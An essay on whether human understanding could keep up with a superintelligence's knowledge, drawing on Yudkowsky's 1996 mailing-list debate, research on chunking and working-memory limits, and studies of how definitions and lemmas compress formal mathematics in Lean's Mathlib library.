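# Whether a superintelligence's knowledge would outrun human understanding

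## The claim and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. Philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued for decades over whether people could understand what such a mind knew. For most of that time they could argue only from analogies, usually with dogs or insects. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures in mathematics, and computers checked some of the proofs before mathematicians had fully understood them, so there is now some evidence on the question.

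Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave one of the more exact versions of the pessimistic view in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He posted it to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to improve human beings through technology. In it he described a step, which he called a perceptual transcend, after which a mind would simply see what people now have to piece together. The idea depends on a specific definition of intelligence.

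### Four parts of smartness

The definition comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. He had announced the essay two weeks earlier, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human".

Smartness, on this definition, depends on what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Beneath these lie two sorts of idea. A primitive is an idea that a mind uses as a single unit, without working through its parts. A structure is an idea that the mind must assemble from several primitives and hold together with effort. The four terms then fall into a grid:

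| | The mind finds it unaided | The mind recognises it once shown |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | Obvious | Obvious in retrospect |
| Structures | Inventable | Comprehensible |

A student who knows what a prime number is will find it obvious that 15 is not prime. She may never have noticed that 3, 5 and 7 are the only three consecutive odd numbers that are all prime, but it is obvious in retrospect once someone points out that one number in any such trio is divisible by 3. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes more work. It starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are missing from the list. Most students can understand this proof, but few would have invented it.

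Yudkowsky compared the gap between the two columns to the difference between P and NP in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows fairly slowly as the problem gets bigger. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly, whether or not it can find one. Most computer scientists expect that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding an answer can be far harder than recognising one. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two numbers, but anyone can repeat the multiplication by hand in a few minutes.

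The comparison is loose, and Yudkowsky said only that the two gaps were "somewhat" alike. P and NP concern how the work grows with the size of a problem, whereas his four terms describe one mind at one time. There is also no guarantee that a person can follow a good idea quickly. The imbalance between finding and recognising still carries over, and it gives some hope that humans could keep up, since they might follow a great deal that they could never have found.

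A member of the list objected that Yudkowsky's "measure of smartness" gave no way to measure anything, and that intelligence was probably a cluster of separate skills. Yudkowsky replied the next day (1996), also under the heading *Re: Singularity-worship*, and accepted that primitives come in many kinds, including visual images, motor skills and causal links. He suggested that the SAT, the American college-entrance test, measures how well people trace single causal links, and added that he did not know why. This hardly answers the objection, because the definition provides useful terms for comparing minds but no scale for measuring them.

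### The perceptual transcend

Yudkowsky says a perceptual transcend happens when the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. In the grid above, the bottom row moves up. Whatever a mind could previously comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever it could previously invent becomes obvious. He wrote that one such step from now, all of human knowledge would be perceptible "in a single flash of experience", as people now take in a picture.

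When someone looks at a photograph of a kitchen, their visual system assembles patches of colour into a table and chairs before they are aware of anything. Yudkowsky was imagining a mind with similar machinery for every subject that humans have ever studied.

The "single flash", however, combines the idea that each structure becomes a unit with the idea that the mind has all the units in view at the same time. The second does not follow from the first. An adult knows tens of thousands of words and uses each as a unit without effort, but she can attend to only a few at once. A mind that saw all of human knowledge together would need better units and also a much greater capacity to attend to many at once.

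Yudkowsky thought the step itself would be "fairly easy to engineer", given enough computing power to automate any structure as a primitive. He said it was an open question whether anyone could then invent a new kind of structure on top of the new primitives. If not, one could still build structures of the old kind out of the new primitives, and a mind made this way might evolve better ones. If that failed too, enough computing power would still allow a "brute-force perception of all human knowledge". He granted that this might lead to a world in which progress was wholly automatic and involved no conscious creativity. He also doubted that a second perceptual transcend would follow the first, because there were probably better methods than this one, which he wrote that he had thought of in "maybe thirty seconds".

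In the 1996 message, Yudkowsky argues that the new mind could handle existing kinds of thought far better, and he hopes that this would lead to something more. He gives no argument that it would have thoughts of a new kind. He has since said that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, so the message should not be read as his present view. It is still worth examining because it proposes a mechanism by which people might be left behind, while most writing on the subject offers only a comparison with animals.

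### The first objection

Yudkowsky was answering Damien Sullivan, who posted under the pseudonym Twirlip of Greymist. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), posted earlier the same day, Sullivan had argued that future minds might be vastly better than humans at inventing things but no better at comprehending them. He took his illustration from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which describes two simple programming languages. In BlooP, a programmer must set a limit in advance on how many times each loop repeats. FlooP removes the limit, and that one change lets it compute anything that any computer can. Hofstadter calls a still more powerful language GlooP, but as far as anyone knows, no such language is possible. Sullivan suspected that humans were like FlooP, already at the top. He thought Yudkowsky had seen one real step up and wrongly assumed that there must be another, but he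 added that he was not sure he was right.

This rests on Turing equivalence, the principle that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper counts as such a computer, so if a superintelligence is a computation, people could in principle work through its thoughts step by step. Yudkowsky replied that this was "practically irrelevant". He argued that the new minds would have primitives that human brains could not comprehend and could simulate only through "billions of years of labor".

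Six days later, in another *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Sullivan treated the reply as a concession. He argued that a dog would never arrive at human thought, even in a billion years, so humans were not in the dog's position if they could simulate these minds at all. "We couldn't invent what they could, but we could understand it", he wrote.

Neither man had quite made his case. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his figure of billions of years, and a great deal depends on it. Sullivan wrongly equated simulating a mind with understanding it. A clerk who carried out a chess program's instructions by hand would produce excellent moves without knowing why any of them was good.

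Yudkowsky also appealed to his own experience. In another message headed *Re: Singularity-worship*, he described "the sheer blank impossibility of imagining someone smarter than you are". That may be an honest report, but failing to imagine a smarter person's thoughts in advance is different from failing to follow them once that person has explained them.

### Vinge's version

Much of the list's vocabulary came from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create minds greater than human within thirty years, and called the event a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which would think like a person but much faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which would be better in some way that speed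 alone could not provide. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. He admitted it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would consist of. The perceptual transcend reads as an attempt, three years later, to describe it.

Vinge's main concern was prediction. Yudkowsky (2001), in a letter titled *Re: What is the singularity?*, likewise explained "singularity" as the breakdown of human forecasts once greater-than-human intelligence exists. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity*, he later placed Vinge in an "Event Horizon" school, distinct from Ray Kurzweil's school of accelerating change and from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. But people often understand what they could not have predicted. Nobody in 1900 foresaw the transistor, yet engineering students now learn how it works in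 a few weeks.

In an aside that bears more directly on understanding, Vinge's essay says that without superhuman minds, technical progress would bring a glut of riches "never properly absorbed". He was describing a world in which people make the discoveries with ordinary tools. On that view, people could fall behind their own civilisation's knowledge even without a superintelligence.

### Four claims in one

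The idea that a superintelligence's knowledge would outrun human understanding is really several ideas, and different evidence bears on each:

1. **Structures do become primitives.** Minds turn ideas that they once had to assemble into units that they use whole. Psychologists study this in people under the name of chunking.
2. **A larger mind could use far larger primitives.** Whatever limits the size and number of the units that people can handle, a mind with more memory and more computing power could go well past it.
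3. **Some of those primitives would be beyond any human.** No amount of time, teaching or notation would bring them within reach. The physicist David Deutsch denies this, on the ground that people can understand anything that can be explained.
4. **Even the learnable ones would arrive too fast.** People could grasp each new idea if they had the time, but the ideas would come more quickly than anyone could absorb them.

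One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Sullivan could have granted that larger minds would use larger primitives and still held that people could unpack each of them. Someone who agrees with Deutsch about what humans can grasp may still expect them to fall hopelessly behind, because a person can be able to understand every book in a library and not live long enough to read them all. The last claim may matter most in practice, and it requires the fewest assumptions about exotic minds.

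The claim also depends on what kind of superintelligence is meant. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others. For example, he pointed out that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition also excludes a program that beats everyone at Go but does nothing else.

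Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5: Forms of Superintelligence*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, but it is not necessarily faster at the tasks humans can do.

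A fast mind of ordinary human quality, or a large enough group of such minds, could produce new ideas faster than people could absorb them. Knowledge that no human could ever grasp would have to come from a mind of higher quality. Bostrom holds that any of these three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three can reach the same results. Humans might also build a mind of higher quality, but they would not necessarily understand what it went on to learn.

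### Checking and understanding

Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, while understanding it means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, adapt it and use it elsewhere. Anyone who repeats Cole's multiplication verifies that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but learns nothing about how to find the factors of the next such number.

Mathematics shows the difference most clearly because its checking can be entirely mechanical. Proofs in journals leave small steps for expert readers to fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. Each line is an axiom or a definition, or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, so a computer can check the whole proof and no understanding of the subject is needed. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib, which a community of volunteers began, is its main library of human mathematics.

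*Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) gives a small example of how the Mathlib library builds on Lean. Lean defines the natural numbers. Mathlib adds the definition of a prime number and a proof of the basic theorem that 2 is prime. Later proofs can then use "prime" without defining it again.

The library has grown this way to over 230,000 theorems and 110,000 definitions, according to *Lean Finder* (2025). *TheoremGraph* (2026), using snapshots from several versions, counted 351,397 named items and more than 9.3 million links from one item to another that it depends on, or about 27 links per item.

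When Lean accepts a proof, the stated conclusion follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the statement is the one they meant and work out why it is true. Even looking things up is hard in a library of this size. *Lean Finder* describes finding the right lemma (a small theorem used to prove a larger one) as a serious obstacle for mathematicians, partly because older search tools often fail unless the user already knows the lemma's exact name.

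## How people turn many items into one

People routinely learn to treat many items as one, and psychologists have measured how they do it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller gave the example of a man learning Morse code. At first the man hears each dot and dash separately. With practice he hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. He still holds only a handful of things in mind at once, but each now carries more of the message. Miller called such a unit a chunk, a group of items that memory stores and recalls as one.

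Chunking uses two kinds of memory. Working memory holds the few items that a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once (older papers usually call it short-term memory). Long-term memory holds what the person has learned over the years. Practice stores a pattern in long-term memory. When the person later recognises that pattern, working memory has to hold only a cue that leads back to it, and she can recall the parts from long-term memory as she needs them.

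### Seven items or four

Miller asked whether working memory holds a fixed amount of information or a fixed number of items. He measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A binary digit (0 or 1) carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand about ten. People can usually repeat about seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits. If the limit were on information, they should be able to repeat only two or three words from the list.

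In an experiment Miller describes, people could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words. The words carried about 50 bits and the digits only nine, so the amount of information varied far more than the number of items. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, and that people can therefore hold more information by making each chunk bigger.

The psychologist Sidney Smith taught himself to remember long strings of binary digits by grouping and renaming them. Hardly anyone can repeat the digits 101000100111001110 after hearing them once. But the digits split into the groups 101, 000, 100, 111, 001 and 110, and each group has a one-digit name in base eight, so the whole string becomes 504716. Most people can remember that, and anyone who knows the code can turn it back into the original 18 digits. After long practice with codes of this kind, Smith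 could repeat about 40 binary digits.

He also gave the codes to 20 volunteers, who studied them for five or ten minutes. They all improved, but by less than the arithmetic predicted. Miller thought the translation has to be almost automatic, because anyone who stops to work out one group will miss part of the next. Naming a group of items is therefore not enough to make it a primitive, since a volunteer who has to work out that 101 is 5 is still assembling a structure.

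Miller put little weight on the number seven itself. It turned up in several different tests, but he suspected that this was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Nelson Cowan later reviewed a wide variety of data in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and put the real limit at three to five chunks. The two figures conflict less than they seem to. As Chase and Ericsson (1980) explained in *Skilled Memory*, a person's memory span is the length of list she gets right half the time. The amount she can rely on almost every time is smaller, about three or four items. Cowan suggested that the focus of attention has the fixed capacity, and that other stores can hold material briefly without it.

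### Chess positions at a glance

A chess master can look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild most of it from memory. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot discovered this, and Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to find the chunks that made it possible. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each saw a board for five seconds and then tried to reproduce it on an empty one. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

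Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces over random squares. All three players now did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master had no advantage. He did not simply have a better memory than the others, since that would have helped him with any arrangement.

To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put the pieces down. A player would place a few pieces in quick succession and then pause. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand on neighbouring squares, or share a colour and type. Pieces separated by longer pauses had most of these connections not much more often than expected by chance. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

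Chase and Simon estimated from the timing that a player needs about two seconds to recognise a chunk and store a label for it, then a few tenths of a second to recall each piece. They also used chunks to help explain de Groot's finding that masters examine better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. They argued that the master now takes in by fast, unconscious perception what he once had to work out by slow, conscious reasoning, so he is right to say that he "sees" the good move. This is very close to what Yudkowsky called a perceptual transcend, though it covers one board game instead of all human knowledge.

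One master is not much evidence, and part of the result did not fit the theory. If everyone has the same number of places in working memory, the master should have recalled larger chunks than the other two players, but no more of them. He recalled nearly eight per middle-game position, while they recalled between five and six. Chase and Simon suggested that he might have organised his chunks into larger groups, or filled in some pieces from his general knowledge of chess. *Expert Chess Memory* later repeated the experiment and confirmed that a two-second pause marks the edge of a chunk. Its masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study, which it gave as a reason to add large stored patterns, or templates, to the theory.

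Skill gives a small advantage even on scrambled boards, so that result is also less simple than textbooks present it. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) gathered 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's own. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a strong club player and a master, recalled about one more piece on a scrambled board and about five more on a real one.

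Gobet and Simon attributed experts' small advantage on scrambled boards to chance. A few familiar patterns will turn up by accident even on a scrambled board, and someone who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. A master knows about 50,000, by the usual estimate. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* extends the finding beyond chess and argues that it cannot be explained by the theory that experts take in a whole position as a single thing, because a scrambled board has no overall plan to take in. Even when masters feel that they see the board at once, they are at least partly recognising a rapid series of small patterns.

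Those recognitions take years to acquire. Gobet and Simon repeat an earlier estimate that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice and study, or roughly ten years. A player who has put in that time has primitives for chess and very little else.

### Eighty digits

Chess players already have their skill when researchers study them. Chase and Ericsson, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to watch a skill develop from the beginning. They recruited Steve Faloon, an undergraduate with an average memory. Ericsson later recalled in *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, an article in Nautilus, that Faloon was about as typical a student as they could have hoped for.

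Faloon had to repeat random digits that an experimenter read aloud at one per second. If he got a list right, the next was one digit longer, and if he got it wrong, the next was one digit shorter. He began with a span of about seven digits. Chase and Ericsson reported that his span was about 80 after two years and more than 250 hours. In their later paper, *Skill and Working Memory* (1982), they gave his best performance as 82 digits.

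On the fourth day, Faloon explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, his span jumped because he had started to hear the digits as running times. He was a very good long-distance runner and knew which times were fast or slow at many distances. When he heard 3492, he thought of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a "near-world-record mile time". He had replaced four unconnected digits with one thing he already knew. Some groups could not be times, so he later added other codes, such as ages. He remembered 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6.

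Chase and Ericsson tested whether Faloon's memory span depended on turning digits into running times. When they gave him digits that he could not turn into times, his average span fell by 20%, and it would probably have fallen further if he had not found ways to work around this during the session. When they gave him only digits that made good running times, his span rose by 27%, from 15.3 to 19.5.

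They were less sure how he got from a label such as "near-world-record mile time" back to the exact digits. They suggested that each digit becomes attached to some feature of the time, as someone might remember 3:25 as mid-afternoon and just before half past. In later experiments, even expert runners who coded a four-digit number as a time could reliably recover only the first two digits from it, so remembering a chunk does not guarantee remembering everything in it. The trained subjects had evidently also noticed other patterns in the digits.

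After Faloon had practiced with digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him on consonants, and his span was about six. All he had gained was a way to match digits with running times, which didn't help him remember letters. A larger working memory would have helped him with both.

Other results were consistent with this. Nearly all of his groups had three or four digits, and none had more than five. He could keep only about four groups in order, so for longer lists he combined them into larger groups and remembered the arrangement. Even so, 80 digits make at least 16 groups, far too many for working memory. To find out where the rest were stored, Chase and Ericsson had him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before he recalled a list. He forgot little except the last group, because the others were already in long-term memory. By the end of his training, he could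 recall over 90% of the digits from an hour-long session after it was over.

Other people have learned to do what Faloon did. Chase and Ericsson reported that a second subject learned his system and reached 68 digits. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two more people with average spans learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or concrete nouns.

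The experiment shows more about memory than about understanding. Faloon learned nothing new about the number 3492 by calling it a mile time, and doing so did not enable him to do any new arithmetic with it. A chess master's patterns are more useful because they come with knowledge of what to do next. A mind can think with its new primitives only if they are more like the master's patterns than Faloon's running times.

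### Relating the parts

People often have to work out how several things depend on one another, and even with chunking they can do this for only a few things at a time. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford and colleagues (1998) argued that working memory is best measured by the complexity of the relations a person can process in parallel. They defined complexity as the number of things a relation connects. "Taller than" connects two people. Addition connects three numbers, as in 2 + 3 = 5, and a proportion such as 2/3 = 6/9 connects four. Halford thought four was generally the most people could manage (University of Queensland, 1998).

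It is hard to test how many variables people can process at once, because they split a problem into parts or merge several variables into one. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) therefore used problems in which every variable mattered to the answer. Each of the 30 participants saw a bar graph of invented results and had to complete a sentence so that it described the graph correctly. The participants were academic staff and graduate students with experience of this sort of data.

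Suppose people like fresh cakes more than frozen ones, and the difference is greater for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is an interaction between two variables. It becomes a three-way interaction if the extra difference for carrot cake is itself greater when the cakes have icing. A fourth variable would change the size of that effect, and a fifth would change how much the fourth mattered. Each variable had two values, so each added variable doubled the number of bars in the chart, from four for two variables to 32 for five. To make sure they were not just testing how much people could read, Halford's group compared one harder problem with a pair of easier ones that together had as many bars and about as many words.

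In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants were significantly slower and less accurate on problems with four variables than on those with three. With five, they did no better than guessing. One said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford's group concluded that four variables are about the limit.

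A chunk can bring a problem under this limit, but only while its parts don't need separate attention. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment, gives the example of a baker who thinks of "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step. That leaves her free to think about the oven and the flour. But if the mixture curdles, she may need to ask whether the eggs were too cold for the butter. To do that, she has to break the step back into its ingredients, which gives her more things to keep track of.

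People also combine numbers this way. Doctors combine a patient's weight and height into the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor can then consider how three variables are related (the index, age and blood pressure) instead of four. But someone 1.6 metres tall who weighs 64 kilograms has an index of 25, and so does someone 2 metres tall who weighs 100 kilograms. A doctor who thinks only in terms of the index cannot ask whether height matters to blood pressure apart from weight. She can always go back to the two original numbers, but she first has to suspect that there is a reason to.

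*Why is capacity limited?* (1998), a commentary on Halford's original theory, questioned whether the experiments he relied on were representative, and raised problems with his distinction between doing things in parallel and doing them one after another. The 2005 experiment does not fully settle these objections, because it used one kind of puzzle and a small group of people. The puzzle's sentences also describe differences between differences between differences, which are hard to follow in any subject. Nobody in the study had practiced five-way interactions for 250 hours, as Faloon had with digits. With that much practice, some participants might have found patterns that made the graphs easy to read.

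Halford went well beyond his results when he told the University of Queensland that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it". Mathematicians have understood spaces of five and more dimensions since the nineteenth century. They cannot picture these spaces, but they do not need to. They treat a point as a single object and find the distance between two points by squaring the difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. The rule is the same in five dimensions as in two, so nobody has to think about all five coordinates at once.

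Halford measured how many variables a person can relate in one act of thought, without notation or familiar patterns. A statistician can still establish that a five-way interaction exists by calculating it step by step, but she will have trouble seeing it as directly as she sees that one bar is taller than another. She may also never look for it if her usual concepts combine the interacting variables into one.

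### Seeing a picture at once

Yudkowsky's comparison between seeing knowledge and seeing a picture has some merit, because people take in pictures very quickly. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and his colleagues showed volunteers photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal. The volunteers were right about 94% of the time, and their brains responded differently to photographs with and without animals within about 150 milliseconds. Psychologists call what people get from such a brief look the gist of a scene.

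People can count only a few items exactly at a glance. Miller describes an experiment in which people saw a random pattern of dots for a fifth of a second and had to say how many there were. They made no mistakes with up to five or six dots, but could only estimate larger numbers.

People can also miss large changes in a picture that they believe they are seeing in full. In 1997 Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark repeatedly switched between a photograph and an altered copy, with a brief blank screen in between. The blank hid the flicker that would normally draw the eye to the change. Observers knew that something was changing, but they often had to watch the pictures alternate many times before they found it, though it was obvious once they had. Psychologists call this change blindness, and it also happens outside the laboratory. In an experiment published by Daniel Simons and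 Daniel Levin in 1998, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two men carrying a door walked between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. About half of the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing.

These results do not prove that people see only the gist, because people may take in more detail and then lose it, or keep it and fail to compare it with what comes next. Either way, they can use less of a scene than they feel they have in view. The scene probably feels complete partly because they can see any detail as soon as they look at it.

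If a mind could see knowledge in this way, it would know at once what kind of thing it was looking at and could quickly turn to any part. Experts can already do some of this in their own fields. A mathematician may recognise from the first page of a proof what sort of argument is coming, but still miss a wrong sign on page four. People can't compare every part of even a photograph of a kitchen with every other part at once, so human vision is not a model for doing this with a whole subject.

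## How definitions compress mathematics

Mathematicians turn structures into primitives by writing down definitions, so anyone can count how many symbols the definitions save. Psychologists, by contrast, have to infer a chess master's chunks from his pauses.

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied compression in Mathlib, the library of computer-checked mathematics. They argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of everything that follows from the axioms, and that definitions, lemmas and theorems can greatly compress it. Their simplest example is how people write numbers.

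### Naming the powers of ten

Someone who counts with strokes needs 999,999 of them to write 999,999. If she invents signs for ten, a hundred, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand, she needs only nine of each sign and nine strokes, or 54 symbols. The ancient Egyptians wrote numbers this way. Modern notation needs only six digits because it also has signs for the numbers from two to nine, and because a digit's position shows which power of ten it counts.

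Other sets of names give other results:

| Names | How many she needs below a million | Symbols in 999,999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 999,999 |
| A thousand | 1 | 1,998 |
| Powers of ten | 5 | 54 |
| Powers of two | 19 | 12 |
| Perfect squares | 998 | 4 |

The squares work because every whole number is the sum of at most four of them, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. For example, 999,999 is 999² + 43² + 10² + 7². Adding names shortens expressions but takes more memory. Someone with a name for every square could write any whole number in at most four symbols, but she would have to remember 998 names just to reach a million.

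Aksenov and colleagues measure the gain with an "expansion function". For a given set of names, f(s) is the largest number r such that each number up to r can be written with at most s symbols. With strokes alone, f(54) is 54. With names for all the powers of ten, f(54) is 1,999,998, because 1,999,999 is the first number that needs 55 symbols. Nine more symbols raise the limit to 19,999,998. In general, f(s) with these names lies between 10^(s/9 − 1) and 10^(s/9 + 1), so the range grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Few names are needed, because each new one stands for a number ten times as large as the last.

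### When order matters

Strokes are all alike, so only their number matters. Similarly, in a free commutative monoid, only the number of each symbol matters, so *aab* is the same as *aba*. In a free monoid, order matters too, so two letters can form 1,048,576 different strings of length 20, compared with 21 in the commutative case.

Names help much less in the free model. A name for *abba* saves space only in strings that contain exactly *abba*, and most long strings contain few of the patterns that anyone has named. There are also vastly more strings of 900 letters than expressions of 100 symbols that a modest dictionary can produce. Aksenov and colleagues used a counting argument of this kind to prove that if the number of named strings of each length grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, the gain is at most a constant factor. For example, by their formula, 100 symbols cannot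 express every string of 900 letters when there are two letters and one named string of each length from two upwards. By comparison, 100 symbols can express every number up to almost 300 billion when the powers of ten have names. Their method for doing better in the free model needs exponentially many names. A theorem-proving system called Aleph checked these results in Lean.

The order of steps in a proof matters, so one might expect mathematics to behave like the free model. Aksenov and colleagues think formal mathematics as a whole does, because most of it resists compression. Their example is a theorem stating that some long formula in *and*, *or* and *not* is false whichever of its variables are true. For a typical formula of this kind, most computer scientists expect no proof to be much shorter than checking every combination of true and false variables, and the number of combinations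 doubles with each added variable. The paper derives this from the assumption that P and NP differ, but it needs the stronger assumption that such formulas do not all have short proofs, which is also widely believed but unproved. If that stronger assumption is right, some truths would remain unmanageable for people or anything else, whatever definitions they used.

### The tower inside Mathlib

To see which model fits human mathematics better, Aksenov and colleagues took the version of Mathlib from 17 October 2025, with 463,719 definitions, lemmas, theorems and other items. They measured three things about each item:

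- **Depth** is the number of layers of definitions between the item and Lean's basic terms, along the longest path.
- **Wrapped length** is the number of symbols in the item as written, with earlier items used by name. They counted tokens, the words and signs into which Lean splits its source text.
- **Unwrapped length** is the number of basic symbols left after expanding every name, and every name inside those, until no names remain.

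Suppose a definition uses one earlier item three times and another once. If the first unwraps to 10 basic symbols and the second to 5, the new definition unwraps to 35. Repetition makes the unwrapped length grow quickly. If every definition used the previous one twice, ten layers would multiply the length by 1,024.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026), the typical length of an item in the Mathlib library, written out in basic symbols, roughly doubles with each layer. The deepest items are about 300 layers up. The longest, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10^104 symbols, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Its proof takes up about 600 lines in the library.

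The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens from the bottom of the library to the top, with at most a slight upward trend. Some items are far shorter. For example, the library's proof that zero is infinitesimal, in a number system with infinitely small numbers, is eight tokens long and unwraps to 3.6 × 10^31 symbols.

These huge figures include the same material many times. An ordinary laptop can store all of Mathlib, and a reader who has learned a definition does not have to relearn it each time it appears. The unwrapped length therefore measures how much writing the names save rather than how much there is to know.

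The pattern fits the commutative model with few names much better than the free model, but not perfectly. The comparison treats every item in Mathlib as a name, including trivial abbreviations. When Aksenov and colleagues kept only the items that resemble definitions, they got little compression, so much of the compression must come from lemmas and theorems. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) agrees with this, reporting that 43.9% of the links between items arise only in proofs and 8.1% only in statements. It also reports a maximum depth of 84, whereas Aksenov and colleagues found about 300. It used a version of the library that was a few months newer but had only 308,129 items, so the two groups must have counted differently. The figure of one bit per level depends on what counts as a level.

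### Removing the lemmas

Logicians call it a cut when a proof first establishes a lemma and then uses it to prove something else. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that any proof in standard logic can be rewritten without cuts, using a procedure called cut elimination. The new proof may be much longer, however.

Suppose 0 has some property, and whenever a number has the property, the next number has it too. Then 65,536 has the property. A proof without lemmas has to go up one number at a time, which takes 65,536 steps.

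A number is a *safe jump* if adding it to any number with the property gives another number with the property. The number 1 is a safe jump. If *x* is a safe jump, then so is 2*x*, because adding 2*x* is the same as adding *x* twice. Starting from 1, sixteen uses of this lemma show that 65,536, which is 2^16, is a safe jump.

A second lemma applies the same idea to doubling. Call *n* a safe number of doublings if doubling any safe jump *n* times gives another safe jump. One is a safe number of doublings, and if *n* is safe then so is 2*n*, because we can do the *n* doublings twice. Four uses of this lemma show that 16 is a safe number of doublings, and doubling a jump of 1 sixteen times gives a jump of 65,536. A third lemma of the same kind would reduce the four uses to two.

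Each new kind of lemma takes only a few lines to prove, but removing the lemmas layer by layer turns 2 steps into 4, 4 into 16 and 16 into 65,536. Removing one more layer would give 2^65,536 steps, a number with 19,729 digits. Such a stack of powers is called a tower of exponentials.

Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 proved that some theorems have short proofs with lemmas but only enormously long ones without them. Moser and Zach describe Orevkov's version in *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* (2006). It uses a series of formulas in which the *k*th has a proof of length proportional to *k* if lemmas are allowed, while the shortest lemma-free proofs grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) reports that more permissive rules for moving "for all" and "there exists" around in a formula can also shorten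 lemma-free proofs by a similarly enormous amount. Less is known about definitions that merely abbreviate. Barkeshli and colleagues noted in April 2026 that it was still an open problem whether abbreviations can greatly shorten proofs in propositional logic, the logic of *and*, *or* and *not*.

The philosopher George Boolos drew a practical lesson from these results in his 1984 paper *Don't Eliminate Cut*. Aryal (2026) recounts in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that Boolos gave an inference that can be proved in a few pages using a handful of lemmas. Without lemmas, no proof of it would fit in the physical universe.

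Boolos's example shows that Yudkowsky could have been right when he told Damien Sullivan that working through a superintelligence's thoughts step by step was impractical. Even if a person could follow every basic step, there might be far too many of them. But nobody needs to read the long version of Boolos's proof, because anyone with some training in logic can learn the lemmas. Step-by-step expansion would be the only option if the lemmas themselves were beyond human understanding, and these theorems don't imply that any are.

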